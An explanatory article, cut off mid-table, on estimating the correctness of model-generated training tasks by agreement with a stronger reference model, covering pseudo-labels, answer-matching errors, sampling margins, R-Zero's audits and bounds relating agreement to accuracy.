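# Judging model-generated training tasks by agreement with a stronger model's answers

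## Generated tasks, stored answers and the agreement rate

Large language models learn much of what they can do from tasks, which are questions or instructions paired with answers that the training process treats as correct. People wrote most such tasks until a few years ago, but models now write many of them. A *generated task* is a question or instruction that a model wrote for use in training, together with its answer, called the *stored answer*. Stored answers can be wrong, and checking tens of thousands of them by hand is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often have a stronger model (the *reference model*) answer a sample of the questions and report how often its answers match the stored ones. They use this share, the *agreement rate*, to estimate *answer accuracy*, the share of stored answers that are correct.

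### From prompt to training signal

Models generate tasks from a prompt, which may include sample tasks. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 eight sample instructions at a time and had it continue with new ones. One of the researchers then checked 200 of the results by hand. Some later systems need no samples. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tell the model that it is an expert at writing competition problems and ask for one new question with a final answer.

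Suppose a model returns this:

> A bakery packs 156 rolls into bags of 12 and sells the bags for 4 dollars each. At closing time 3 bags are left. How much money has the bakery taken?

The rolls fill 13 bags, the bakery sells 10 of them, and the answer is 40 dollars. The model may write a stored answer along with the question, but a single attempt at a hard problem is not very reliable, so many systems ask a model the question several times and store the most common final answer. If six of eight attempts give 40 and two give 52 because they count all 13 bags as sold, the system stores 40. A stored answer supplied by a model, usually through a majority vote like this one, is called a *pseudo-label*.

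Different kinds of training use the stored answer differently. In supervised fine-tuning, the learner is trained to imitate the stored answer, which usually includes the working as well as the result. Training makes the learner more likely to produce each successive word of that text after the question. If the stored solution ends in 52, training pushes the learner towards 52 as strongly as it would have pushed it towards 40.

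In reinforcement learning the learner writes its own solutions, and the stored answer serves only to score them: 1 for an attempt whose final answer matches, 0 for any other. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with the others on the same question. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, write the comparison in its simplest form as

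$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group. (The full algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the scores.) Let the learner make eight attempts at the bakery problem, again with six answers of 40 and two of 52. With 40 as the stored answer, the average is 0.75, each correct attempt gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75, and training makes solutions of the correct kind more likely. Now let the stored answer be 52 by mistake. The average drops to 0.25, the correct attempts get −0.25 and the wrong ones get +0.75. On this question the learner is now practising how to forget the unsold bags.

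Reinforcement learning is appealing partly because it can get a lot out of a small set of tasks. In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on 500 human-annotated problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems much like the bakery one. The model scored 74.5% on the test problems after fine-tuning and 91.2% after reinforcement learning.

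### Four things called quality

Papers on generated tasks often speak of "quality", and the word covers at least four properties that can come apart.

One is validity. A *valid task* is clear, complete and free of contradiction, and its answers can be graded as right or wrong. *MathClean* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of sound and flawed mathematics problems, includes an example in which 64 students are to form groups of 32.5 students each. There is no correct number of groups, but a model that divides 64 by 32.5 will still report one. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the model GPT-5.6-Sol to sort 1,317 invalid generated questions by defect. The largest classes were contradictions (29%), questions without a solution (27%) and ambiguities (24%), while missing information was notably less common. Some cases are debatable. Liang and colleagues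 also label a problem erroneous because one child completes 1.5 more skips than another, and nobody skips half a time. The arithmetic still gives a single definite average, so readers could disagree about whether the problem is flawed.

A valid task can have a wrong stored answer, as the bakery problem does when 52 is stored with it. Li and colleagues built a training method that teaches a model to reject invalid questions. From the fourth round of training on, at least 94.5% of the sampled questions were valid, but in the tenth round the majority-vote answers to the valid questions matched the checked reference answers only 54.69% of the time.

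A task can be valid and correctly answered but still useless because it is too easy or too hard for the learner. If all eight attempts at the bakery problem give 40, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems and had the model gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. For roughly 88% of the problems, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Difficulty depends on both the problem and the learner. On a harder subset of these problems, switching to a different learner moved 32.3% of them between the classes "always failed", "mixed" and "always solved". On the same subset, letting gpt-oss-120b write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt instead of 16,000 cut the share of always-failed problems from 33.1% to 10.6%.

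Finally, variety is a property of the whole set, so checking tasks one at a time cannot show that it is missing. When Guo and colleagues gave a generator one sample question asking for the degree of a polynomial, it returned three more questions asking for the same thing. All three are valid and have correct stored answers. Counting distinct wordings can also overstate variety. In one set of generated questions that Li and colleagues examined, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample of 200, but a measure based on similar wording had split the most common type into 22 clusters.

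Generated tasks can also be varied but invalid. Guo and colleagues reduced the sameness by also giving the generator a general description of the kind of problem they wanted. One of the more varied questions that resulted is new and looks advanced. It concerns an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation that comes with a sequence of whole numbers $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$ The task is to find $a_{25}$, given that $a_p = 1$ for every prime $p$. A textbook formula, $a_{25} = a_5^2 - 5$, gives the stored answer, −4. But no elliptic curve over the rational numbers meets the condition, because every such curve has a negative $a_p$ at infinitely many primes.

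Other papers divide these properties differently. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses three headings, and its "quality" covers both the soundness of a sample and the correctness of its answer. For generated programming problems, *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) scores originality, difficulty, diversity and the quality of the test cases, which are used to check solutions as stored answers are in mathematics. Separating validity from correctness matters here because an agreement rate is direct evidence of correctness, weaker evidence of validity, and almost no evidence of difficulty or diversity. A set of ten thousand questions about the degree of a polynomial could have an agreement rate close to 100% and still be easy and repetitive.

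### Why people check so few answers

Wang and colleagues write that human-written tasks are hard to obtain because inventing a task takes creativity and writing its solution takes expertise. Checking a stored answer takes only the expertise, but there are usually too many answers for people to check. Liang and colleagues cite OpenMathInstruct, a family of data sets with more than 14 million generated question-and-answer pairs, and call human evaluation on that scale "prohibitively costly". At one minute per pair, the work would take over 230,000 hours, or more than a century for one person working full-time.

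A grader perhaps needs only a minute for the bakery question, but harder material takes more time and people who are harder to find. Liang and colleagues recruited science and engineering graduate students from leading universities for their own benchmark, which has only a few thousand items, and screened the students for mathematical ability. The elliptic curve question would need a grader who knows number theory, because one who knew only the formula would get −4 and approve it. Annotation is also expensive in finance, where Lu and colleagues generated more than 14,000 questions from 340 that experts had curated. Paying experts to check all 14,000 would bring back most of the expense that generating them was meant to avoid. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) raise the longer-term concern that dependence on human labels may hold back systems that could eventually surpass the people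 doing the labelling.

When a task is a piece of code, a computer can run it to check the answer, as in *Absolute Zero* (2025). No such check is readily available for most word problems, or for questions in law or medicine, so a stronger model is the obvious substitute for an expert.

### What the stronger model does

A stronger model can take any of three jobs, and descriptions of data sets do not always make clear which one it had.

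The stronger model can answer the question without seeing the stored answer. Li and colleagues prepared reference answers this way. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol only the question, first to decide whether it was valid and then, in a separate call, to solve it. A further step, *answer matching*, has to decide whether the model's answer and the stored answer mean the same thing even if they are written differently, for instance as "40", "40.00" or "forty dollars".

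The stronger model can instead act as a judge, which sees the task and an answer together and assesses them. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes training a model to do this. The model receives a problem and a candidate solution, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect without producing its own solution. Judging works for more kinds of task than blind answering does. A request for an essay, for example, has no single right answer to match, and Chu and colleagues have a judge model score the responses to such tasks. But a judge is less independent because it sees the proposed answer, and it may well accept a fluent solution with one slip in the middle.

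The stronger model can also write the stored answer itself. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o generate both the questions and the answers, and stored the most common of several responses to each question. Comparing those stored answers with GPT-4o's later answers would mostly measure whether GPT-4o repeats itself.

What follows is mainly about blind answering, which produces agreement rates. It also covers judges and answer-writers where they affect how to interpret the rate.

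### Agreement, self-consistency, audits and filters

For a sample of $n$ tasks, let $s_i$ be the stored answer to task $i$ and $r_i$ the reference model's answer. The agreement rate is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \equiv r_i],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if answer matching treats the two answers as the same, and 0 if it does not. If 150 of 200 sampled tasks match, $A$ is 75%. Answer accuracy has the same form with the true answer in place of $r_i$, so the two quantities coincide if the reference model is always right and the matching never errs. Neither condition is safe to assume. In particular, two models can give the same wrong answer, a *shared error*, which raises the agreement rate and leaves answer accuracy where it was. Li and colleagues put a warning to this effect into their instructions for the model that reviewed their reference answers: "Do not assume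 agreement means correctness."

A model's *self-consistency* on a question is the share of its $M$ attempts that give the most common answer. In the bakery example this is six out of eight, or 0.75. Self-consistency is easy to confuse with the agreement rate because both count matching answers, but it involves only one model. A model with a stable misconception can therefore score 1.0 on a question it always gets wrong. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) states that the score measures "answer agreement, not correctness".

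How often the agreed answer is correct depends on the questions. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 29,434 problems with known answers. When at least half of its eight attempts agreed, the majority answer was right 87% of the time. On the 9,218 problems where no more than six of the eight agreed, it was right 69% of the time, and these are the problems from which the model has most to learn. Even unanimous answers can be wrong. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions about videos, and all eight attempts gave the same wrong option in 21.3% of cases. Attempts are more likely to match on a wrong answer in multiple choice than with open numerical answers, so this figure probably does not apply to word problems.

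Researchers use both kinds of agreement in two ways. An *audit* measures the quality of a data set without changing it. An *agreement filter* keeps or drops tasks according to how far answers agree. Huang and colleagues did both in one project. Their audit compared the stored answers to 200 questions with answers from GPT-4o. Their filter kept a question if between three and seven of the model's ten attempts gave the majority answer. It dropped unanimous questions as well as those with scattered answers because it was mainly meant to select questions of suitable difficulty. The filter in *Learning What to Practice* also compares the vote shares of the two leading answers, because a near-tie may produce a different pseudo-label the next time the model answers.

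When a data set is described as having "high agreement", readers need to know whether agreement was used to measure the tasks or to filter them. If a team drops every task on which the stored answer and the reference model's answer differ, the agreement rate of the remaining tasks, computed from those same answers, is 100% regardless of their answer accuracy. The agreement rate before filtering would be more useful, as would an audit of the remaining tasks by a different checker.

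## How the agreement rate is computed, and what published audits report

Computing an agreement rate takes only a few lines of code, but the auditor's choices can move the result by ten points or more. These choices are which tasks to sample, how to put the questions to the reference model, how to find the final answer in each response, and when to treat two answers as the same.

### From a data set to a percentage

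The auditor first chooses which tasks the rate should describe. If a generator writes 8,000 questions and a filter keeps a fraction of them, the full set and the kept set can have quite different agreement rates. The kept set matters more for judging what the learner will practise on. If a system generates tasks in rounds, each round needs its own sample, because later questions may be harder. The auditor then draws tasks at random from the chosen set. Many files group tasks by topic or difficulty, so the first 200 may not represent the whole set.

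For each sampled task, the auditor needs the stored answer exactly as training will use it, which for a pseudo-label is the majority answer rather than any single attempt. The auditor then gives the reference model only the question and an instruction to put its final answer in a recognisable place, usually inside LaTeX's `\boxed` command. One attempt per question takes the least compute, but strong models make occasional mistakes, and a mistake on a task whose stored answer is correct lowers the agreement rate. Taking the majority answer from several attempts removes some of these mistakes, but not those the model makes consistently.

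A program then extracts the final answer from each response. Some responses contain none, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens or ignored the format. Suppose that, of 200 sampled tasks, 150 match, 40 differ, and 10 have no reference answer the program can find. The agreement rate is 75% if the auditor counts those 10 as disagreements and 78.9% if the auditor leaves them out. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking model reasoning, excludes problems whose reference solution has no boxed answer but counts model responses with no boxed answer as wrong. Either convention is defensible as long as readers know which one the auditor used.

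Finally, answer matching decides which pairs of answers are equivalent, and the auditor reports the share that match.

### Sampling error

A sample only gives an estimate of the rate for the whole set. For a random sample of $n$ tasks with agreement rate $A$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}},$$

so 150 matches out of 200 give 75% plus or minus 6.0 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. When an auditor compares two data sets, the errors of both samples count, and the margin for the difference between two rates near 75% is about 8.5 points with 200 tasks in each sample. A five-point difference between two such audits could easily be noise.

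The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when the agreement rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 50 tasks in a sample match, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 93% to 100%.

The main audits below use between 100 and 500 tasks per figure. Because a model does the answering, a few thousand would often be affordable. But a larger sample reduces only sampling error. If the matching rejects one correct answer in seven, a sample of 10,000 tasks will give a precise but biased estimate.

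### How answer matching goes wrong

A *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, is the program or model that decides whether two answers match. Rule-based checkers clean up both answers and compare them as text, numbers or algebraic expressions. The rules in *Auditing the Judge* are typical. For GSM8K, a set of word problems, the checker compares numbers, so it treats 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer. For MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, it standardises the LaTeX and compares the resulting text, and it compares numbers only when both answers are plain decimals. One half written in two LaTeX styles therefore matches, but 1/2 does not match 0.5.

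More rules would fix this case, but some equivalences depend on the question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and 0.5π and 90°, which are equal if the question is about angles. To measure how often rules fail, they collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o compared each response with the known answer and labelled it right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgement on a subset of 1,000. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of the correct answers.

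Huang, Zeng and colleagues also found that checkers rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote the responses, because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers. This is a problem for agreement audits, which use strong models and are most needed on hard tasks.

*TinyV* (2025) used language models to re-evaluate 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and found that about 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. This is a share of the rejections, so it does not mean that the checker rejects 38.5% of correct answers. If the same share of mismatches were actually agreements in an audit that reported 70% agreement, the real rate would be almost 82%.

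Much of the trouble with matching answers comes from trivial differences in formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 known answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a mistake, so the test needs no human or model to judge the verdicts. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of answer and rewrite. For that library's default LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Real responses do not contain these variants at equal rates, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the error in any particular audit. Still, "we matched answers with a standard library" is an incomplete description, because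 the verdicts also depend on how the library is configured.

Xin also found a rule-based checker that errs in the other direction. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. This tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals, but it also makes the checker accept 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In the tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, whose answers are often large, so an audit with this checker could miss them.

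A rule-based checker can mark a correct answer wrong because it can't find the answer in the response, or because it finds the answer but doesn't match it to the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures across 36 models and 15 sets of tasks. Every model was asked to finish with the words "Final answer:", and the checker's scores were compared with labels from a language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open mathematics questions, the checker's score for Llama-3 70B was 30.4 points too low, and 29.0 of those points came from answers it couldn't find. The score for Gemma-3 4B was 11.8 points too low, and 10.6 of those points came from failed matches. An auditor whose reference model behaves like Llama-3 70B needs a better prompt or extraction program, because better equivalence rules will help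 little.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts examine questions on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. Graders had rejected correct answers in 40 of 56 cases from the PHYBench benchmark and 48 of 74 from PRISM-Physics. One question was about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the second, but the grader measured how many edits would turn one expression into the other and awarded zero. Most of the remaining cases had faulty questions or reference answers, and the model was at fault in only three of the 130. The experts saw only cases that the graders had already rejected, so these proportions do not apply to answers in general.

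A language model can do the matching instead, which solves many formatting problems. On a third benchmark, UGPhysics, where a language model assists the grader, Ansari and colleagues found only 3 grading errors among 22 rejected questions. But Gupta and Joshi (2026), who surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, concluded that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while model-based ones tend to accept wrong ones. They cite an experiment on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, including a model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

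These two kinds of error partly cancel in an agreement rate, and this can be more misleading than a constant bias. If $m$ is the share of tasks on which the two answers really are equivalent, $f^-$ the share of equivalent pairs that the checker rejects and $f^+$ the share of different pairs that it accepts, then the measured rate is

$$A = (1-f^-)\,m + f^+(1-m).$$

Suppose that the true agreement between the stored answers and the reference model falls from 80% to 50% over several rounds of training. With the error rates from that experiment, the rule-based checker would measure a fall from 72% to 45%. The model-based checker would measure a fall from 74% to 59%, which is half the true decline, because its figure is too low at the start and too high at the end.

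Checking answers is much easier when they are short and the checker only has to compare them. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two open models relabelled 1,770 outcomes that strict text matching had sorted into three classes. They agreed with the strict labels 96.6% and 95.9% of the time, and most disagreements were over answers that the matching program could not parse. On the 1,515 outcomes it could parse, both models agreed with the labels 98.2% of the time.

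A sensible compromise is to run the rules first and send only the rejected pairs to a model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues built such a checker. It recovered about three more correct answers in every hundred than the rules alone, and over 98% of its acceptances were right. Somebody should also read a sample of the remaining mismatches. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a similar review of an automatic checker, in which researchers inspected 80 disputed verdicts and assigned each to one of four causes: a real error by the checker, an ambiguous reference answer, several valid answers, or a faulty label. In an agreement audit, only some of these causes are reasons to distrust the stored answer.

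Answer matching can also introduce errors before the audit starts, because a majority vote has to group equivalent answers. Suppose ten attempts at a problem all reach one half, but five write it as 1/2 and five as 0.5. A strict text comparison would record a tie and a self-consistency of 0.5 instead of 1.

### R-Zero's two audits

The R-Zero system of Huang and colleagues starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the Challenger, learns to write questions, and the other, the Solver, learns to answer them. To train the Challenger, the system has the Solver answer each new question ten times and computes $\hat{p}$, the share of attempts that give the majority answer. The Challenger's reward is

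$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which the Solver splits five to five earns the full reward of 1, a three or seven earns 0.6, and a unanimous ten earns nothing. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver votes on each in the same way, and the questions with three to seven matching votes go into the training set with their majority answers. The Solver trains on the kept questions for 15 steps, after which the next round begins.

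So for every stored answer in the training set, at least three of the Solver's ten attempts gave a different answer. The reward also pushes the Challenger towards questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, which may happen because a question is hard or because it is ambiguous. The majority answers are therefore likely to be unreliable, and to become less reliable if the Challenger gets better at producing such questions.

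The researchers tested this with the 4-billion-parameter version. They sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and had GPT-4o answer them, assuming it to be "a perfect annotator". The stored answers matched GPT-4o's on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The paper reports these figures as the "true accuracy" of the stored answers, but they are only that if GPT-4o answered every question correctly.

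With 200 questions per round, the margins of error are 5.6, 6.4 and 6.7 points. The 16-point fall from the first round to the third is well outside the margin of about 9 points for a difference between two rounds. The fall from 79% to 69% is only just outside that margin, and the fall from 69% to 63% could be chance. The data support a decline, but they cannot show whether it was slowing.

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o's answers as evidence that the questions became harder. The Solver from the end of the first round matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first set of questions and 47% of the third. Harder questions would explain the drop, but so would more mistakes by GPT-4o or a growing share of questions with no correct answer. A 2026 reanalysis of R-Zero's questions examined the last possibility.

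An appendix reports a second audit, which uses answers from Gemini, covers models of three sizes and extends to a fourth round. The table shows both audits alongside the 4B model's average score on mathematics benchmarks, all in per cent.

| Training step | GPT-4o agreement, 4B | Gemini agreement, 4B | Gemini agreement, 1.7B | Gemini agreement, 0.6B | Benchmark score, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
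| 15 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 48.06 |
| 30 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 48.44 |
| 45 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 49.12 |
| 60 | – | 42.2 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 46.52 |

The appendix mentions a sample of 500 questions from "a later training iteration", but it is unclear how many questions each figure is based on. However, all twelve Gemini figures are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each were based on 500 questions. In that case, their margins of error would be about 4 points.

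For the 4B model, the Gemini audit gives a rate 8 points lower than the GPT-4o audit at step 15 and 14 points lower at step 45. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Gemini may be better at math and have caught errors that GPT-4o shared with the Solver, but the two audits differ in more than the reference model. They used different samples, and the GPT-4o figures describe filtered questions, while the appendix does not specify whether its questions had passed the filter. The matching could differ too. For its benchmark scores, the project had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers without seeing the question, which leaves it no way to tell whether 0.5π and 90° are equivalent. Testing both reference models on the same questions with the same matching rule would have shown how much of the gap came from the choice of model.

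The second audit tried to explain why R-Zero's models improve for a while and then get worse. The growing share of wrong stored answers is an obvious suspect, but it probably isn't the only cause, because the models began to decline at very different agreement rates. The 0.6B model performed best at step 15, when its agreement rate was 70.6%, while the 4B model kept improving until step 45, when its rate was down to 48.8%. At every step in the table, the three sizes have agreement rates within 3.4 points of one another, yet at steps 30 and 45 the smallest model was already past its peak and the largest was still improving.

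The similarity across model sizes may result from the design. Each Challenger adjusts its questions until its own Solver's answers are split, so a better Solver gets harder questions and may well end up with about the same proportion of wrong majority answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that, besides wrong answers, the collapse also comes from the loss of diversity and build-up of biases that occur when a model trains only on its own output.

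Another version used a single model to both write and answer the questions. Agreement was lower in every round, at 63.4%, 46.6%, 32.6% and 33.8%. The benchmark score fell after the first round and kept falling. Unlike in the comparison between sizes, the version with less agreement performed worse, though sharing one model between the two roles could have hurt performance in other ways.

Both R-Zero audits compare one model's answers with another's. *Tempo-Zero*, which covers video questions, needed no reference model because its questions come from small simulated worlds, and running the simulation gives the answer. Majority voting would have stored a wrong answer for 52.5% of 7,420 questions, with a margin of error of about one point. The rate was 56.8% for the 4B model and 48.2% for the 8B model. Video questions are a different kind of task, but these figures make R-Zero's later agreement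 rates look quite plausible.

### Audits with other designs

R-Zero treats the reference model's answer as the truth, so a mismatch counts against the stored answer. An earlier paper, *QOG* (Zhou, Hu and Wang, 2024), counts a mismatch against the question instead. The researchers trained small models to turn a passage of text into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4 then answered 100 questions from each generator, and the generator's score was the number of questions on which GPT-4 picked the stored answer. The researchers took a match to mean that the question was logical and answerable, and they write that "high quality only indicates answerability".

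Llama 3-8B, the largest generator tested, scored 94. Variants of the largest version of T5, an older type of model, scored between 77 and 85, and variants of the smallest scored between 53 and 64. With samples of 100, the margins of error are wide, so the three variants of the largest T5 are hard to tell apart. The scores also make the weakest generators look better than they are, because a random guess among four options matches the stored answer a quarter of the time. If GPT-4 guessed on every unanswerable question and answered all the others as stored, a score of 53 would mean that only about 37 of the 100 questions were answerable, while a score of 94 would mean about 92 were. Agreement rates for multiple-choice tasks need this correction for guessing, which is mostly unnecessary for open numerical answers.

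A mismatch in *QOG* can mean that the question was fine but the generator stored the wrong option, or that GPT-4 answered incorrectly. The agreement rate alone cannot separate these cases, so blaming one of them is the researchers' interpretation.

Cui and Wang (2023), in *Ada-Instruct*, dealt with part of this problem by giving their checker human-written tasks as well. They had fine-tuned a model on ten sample tasks to generate thousands more, and ChatGPT supplied the answers. To check the tasks, they showed ChatGPT 200 generated ones of each type and asked whether each was "coherent and logically sound". In this check ChatGPT judged the tasks without answering them, so the result is an approval rate rather than an agreement rate. It approved 80.5% of the generated programming tasks and 93.0% of the human-written ones. For common-sense questions, the rates were 62.0% and 65.0% respectively.

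The approval rate for human-written tasks serves as a ceiling for the generated ones. ChatGPT approved 62% of the generated common-sense questions and 65% of the questions that people had written for an established benchmark. Its standards or misunderstandings therefore probably explain most of the rejections, rather than defects in the generated questions. For the programming tasks, the gap of 12.5 points seems to reflect a real difference in quality.

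An agreement audit can also have the reference model answer human-written problems whose answers are known. The percentage of its answers marked wrong gives a rough measure of how many mismatches come from the reference model and the answer matching. The human-written problems need to be about as hard as the generated ones, and the reference model should not have seen them in training. Both conditions are hard to meet with public benchmarks.

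*Ada-Instruct* also reports a lower rate of correct answers than of sound tasks. ChatGPT judged 80.5% of the tasks coherent, but only 46.9% of the generated programs passed when Cui and Wang ran them against test cases. Some of the failures may be due to errors in the tests, which a model also wrote.

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used agreement to decide which problems to inspect. In this contest, 19 models each write 30 mathematics problems and try to solve the other models' problems. A rule-based checker compares each solution with the author model's answer. If every solver's answer matches, the problem goes straight into the scoring. If any solver's answer differs, a verifier (GPT-5.4) receives the problem, the author model's answer, and the differing answers with the solvers' reasoning. The verifier decides whether the problem has a single well-defined solution and, if so,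 which of the solvers' answers is correct. That answer then replaces the author model's.

This procedure is good at catching authors' mistakes. In one problem, the model Kimi-K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its own answer was 199. On a clock face, the condition means that any two chosen numbers must be at least three places apart. The valid subsets are the empty set, 12 single numbers, 42 pairs, 40 triples and 3 sets of four, for a total of 98. The verifier adopted 98, which most of the solvers had found. A simple agreement audit would have recorded only a mismatch.

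The verifier excluded 11 of the 570 problems, or 1.9%. This figure counts only the defects it found among the problems it received, so it isn't the share of defective problems in the whole set. Every solver was marked correct on about 39% of the valid problems, and none of these reached the verifier except those where it had replaced the author's answer. A defective problem will go undetected if all the models repair or ignore the defect in the same way, as they might with a problem that divides 64 students into groups of 32.5. The procedure also can't supply the right answer when all the solvers are wrong in different ways, because the verifier chooses among their answers.

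To check the verifier, Xu and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated the inspection of 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. When both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. The researchers worked through the two problems where the answers differed and found that each model had been wrong once. Each model corrected its mistake after two more attempts and a vote. The comparison does not cover the problems that neither model had reason to inspect.

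## What an agreement rate implies about correctness

In R-Zero's third round, GPT-4o's answers matched 63% of the stored answers. The share of stored answers that were correct could have been higher or lower, depending on how often GPT-4o made mistakes and how often the Solver had made the same ones.

### The gap between agreement and accuracy

Assume for now that every task has exactly one correct answer and that answer matching is perfect. (An auditor who knows a checker's error rates can correct the agreement rate for them first.)

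Let $a$ be answer accuracy and $b$ the reference model's accuracy on the same tasks. Tasks on which both answers are right count towards both $a$ and the agreement rate $A$. Answer accuracy also includes the share of tasks on which only the stored answer is right, $u$. Agreement instead includes the share on which both models give the same wrong answer, $w$. Subtracting gives

$$a - A = u - w.$$

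If $u$ and $w$ happen to be equal, the agreement rate equals the accuracy, however bad the reference model is. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example in which two classifiers each sort four items into two classes. Each classifier is right about two items, which is no better than chance. They agree on one item that both get right and on one that both get wrong, so the agreement rate is 50%, the same as each classifier's accuracy.

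An auditor who doesn't know $u$ and $w$ can still limit the gap. Both consist entirely of tasks that the reference model gets wrong, so neither can exceed $1-b$, and

$$A-(1-b) \;\le\; a \;\le\; A+(1-b).$$

If $A$ is 0.63 and the reference model is right on 80% of the tasks, answer accuracy can be anything from 0.43 to 0.83. It is 0.83 if the stored answer is right on every task that the reference model gets wrong, and 0.43 if the stored answer repeats all the reference model's mistakes. Neither extreme is likely, but the agreement rate alone can't exclude them, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow the range.

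The range is narrower when the agreement rate is higher than the reference model's accuracy. The two answers can't both be right more often than the reference model is right, so the excess agreement must come from shared errors. With $A$ at 0.95 and $b$ at 0.80, the two answers share an error on at least 15% of the tasks, and answer accuracy lies between 0.75 and 0.85, not at the 0.95 that the audit seems to show.

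### Assuming independent errors

To get a single estimate, the auditor has to assume something about how the two sets of errors are related. The simplest assumption is independence, which means that the stored answer is right equally often whether the reference model is right or wrong. Both answers are then right on a share $ab$ of the tasks and both are wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. If $c$ is the chance that two wrong answers coincide,

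$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{A-(1-b)c}{b-(1-b)c}.$$

With $A = 0.63$, $b = 0.80$ and $c = 0.10$, this gives 0.61/0.78, or about 0.78. Setting $c$ to zero raises the result only to 0.79, because independent errors seldom fall on the same task. The result depends much more on $b$. A reference model that is right 70% of the time would imply an answer accuracy of 90%, and one that is right 90% of the time would imply 70%. The auditor therefore needs the reference model's accuracy on the generated tasks themselves, and a benchmark score is a good substitute only if the benchmark is about as hard as those tasks. Sampling error also grows a little, from 6.7 points on the agreement rate to 8.6 points on the estimate of $a$.

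A change in $b$ can also distort the trend in agreement rates. Suppose that GPT-4o was right on 95% of R-Zero's first-round questions and on 80% of its third-round questions. With $c$ at 0.10, the agreement rates of 79% and 63% would correspond to answer accuracies of 83% and 78%. Accuracy would have fallen by only 5 points while agreement fell by 16. These values of $b$ are made up, but some decline in $b$ is plausible if the questions got harder.

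Assuming independence is usually too optimistic, because some questions are harder than others for every model. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The stored answers are right on 94% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and the reference model is right on 100% and 60%. Overall, the stored answers are 72% accurate and the reference model is 80% accurate. If errors are independent within each half and $c$ is 0.10, the two agree on 63% of tasks. Using that agreement rate and the reference model's overall accuracy, the formula gives 78% for the accuracy of the stored answers, which is 6 percentage points too high.

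The table shows the outcomes for 100 tasks in each case so far. In every column, the agreement rate is 63% and the reference model is right on 80 tasks.

| Outcome | Lowest accuracy | Easy and hard tasks | Independent errors | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
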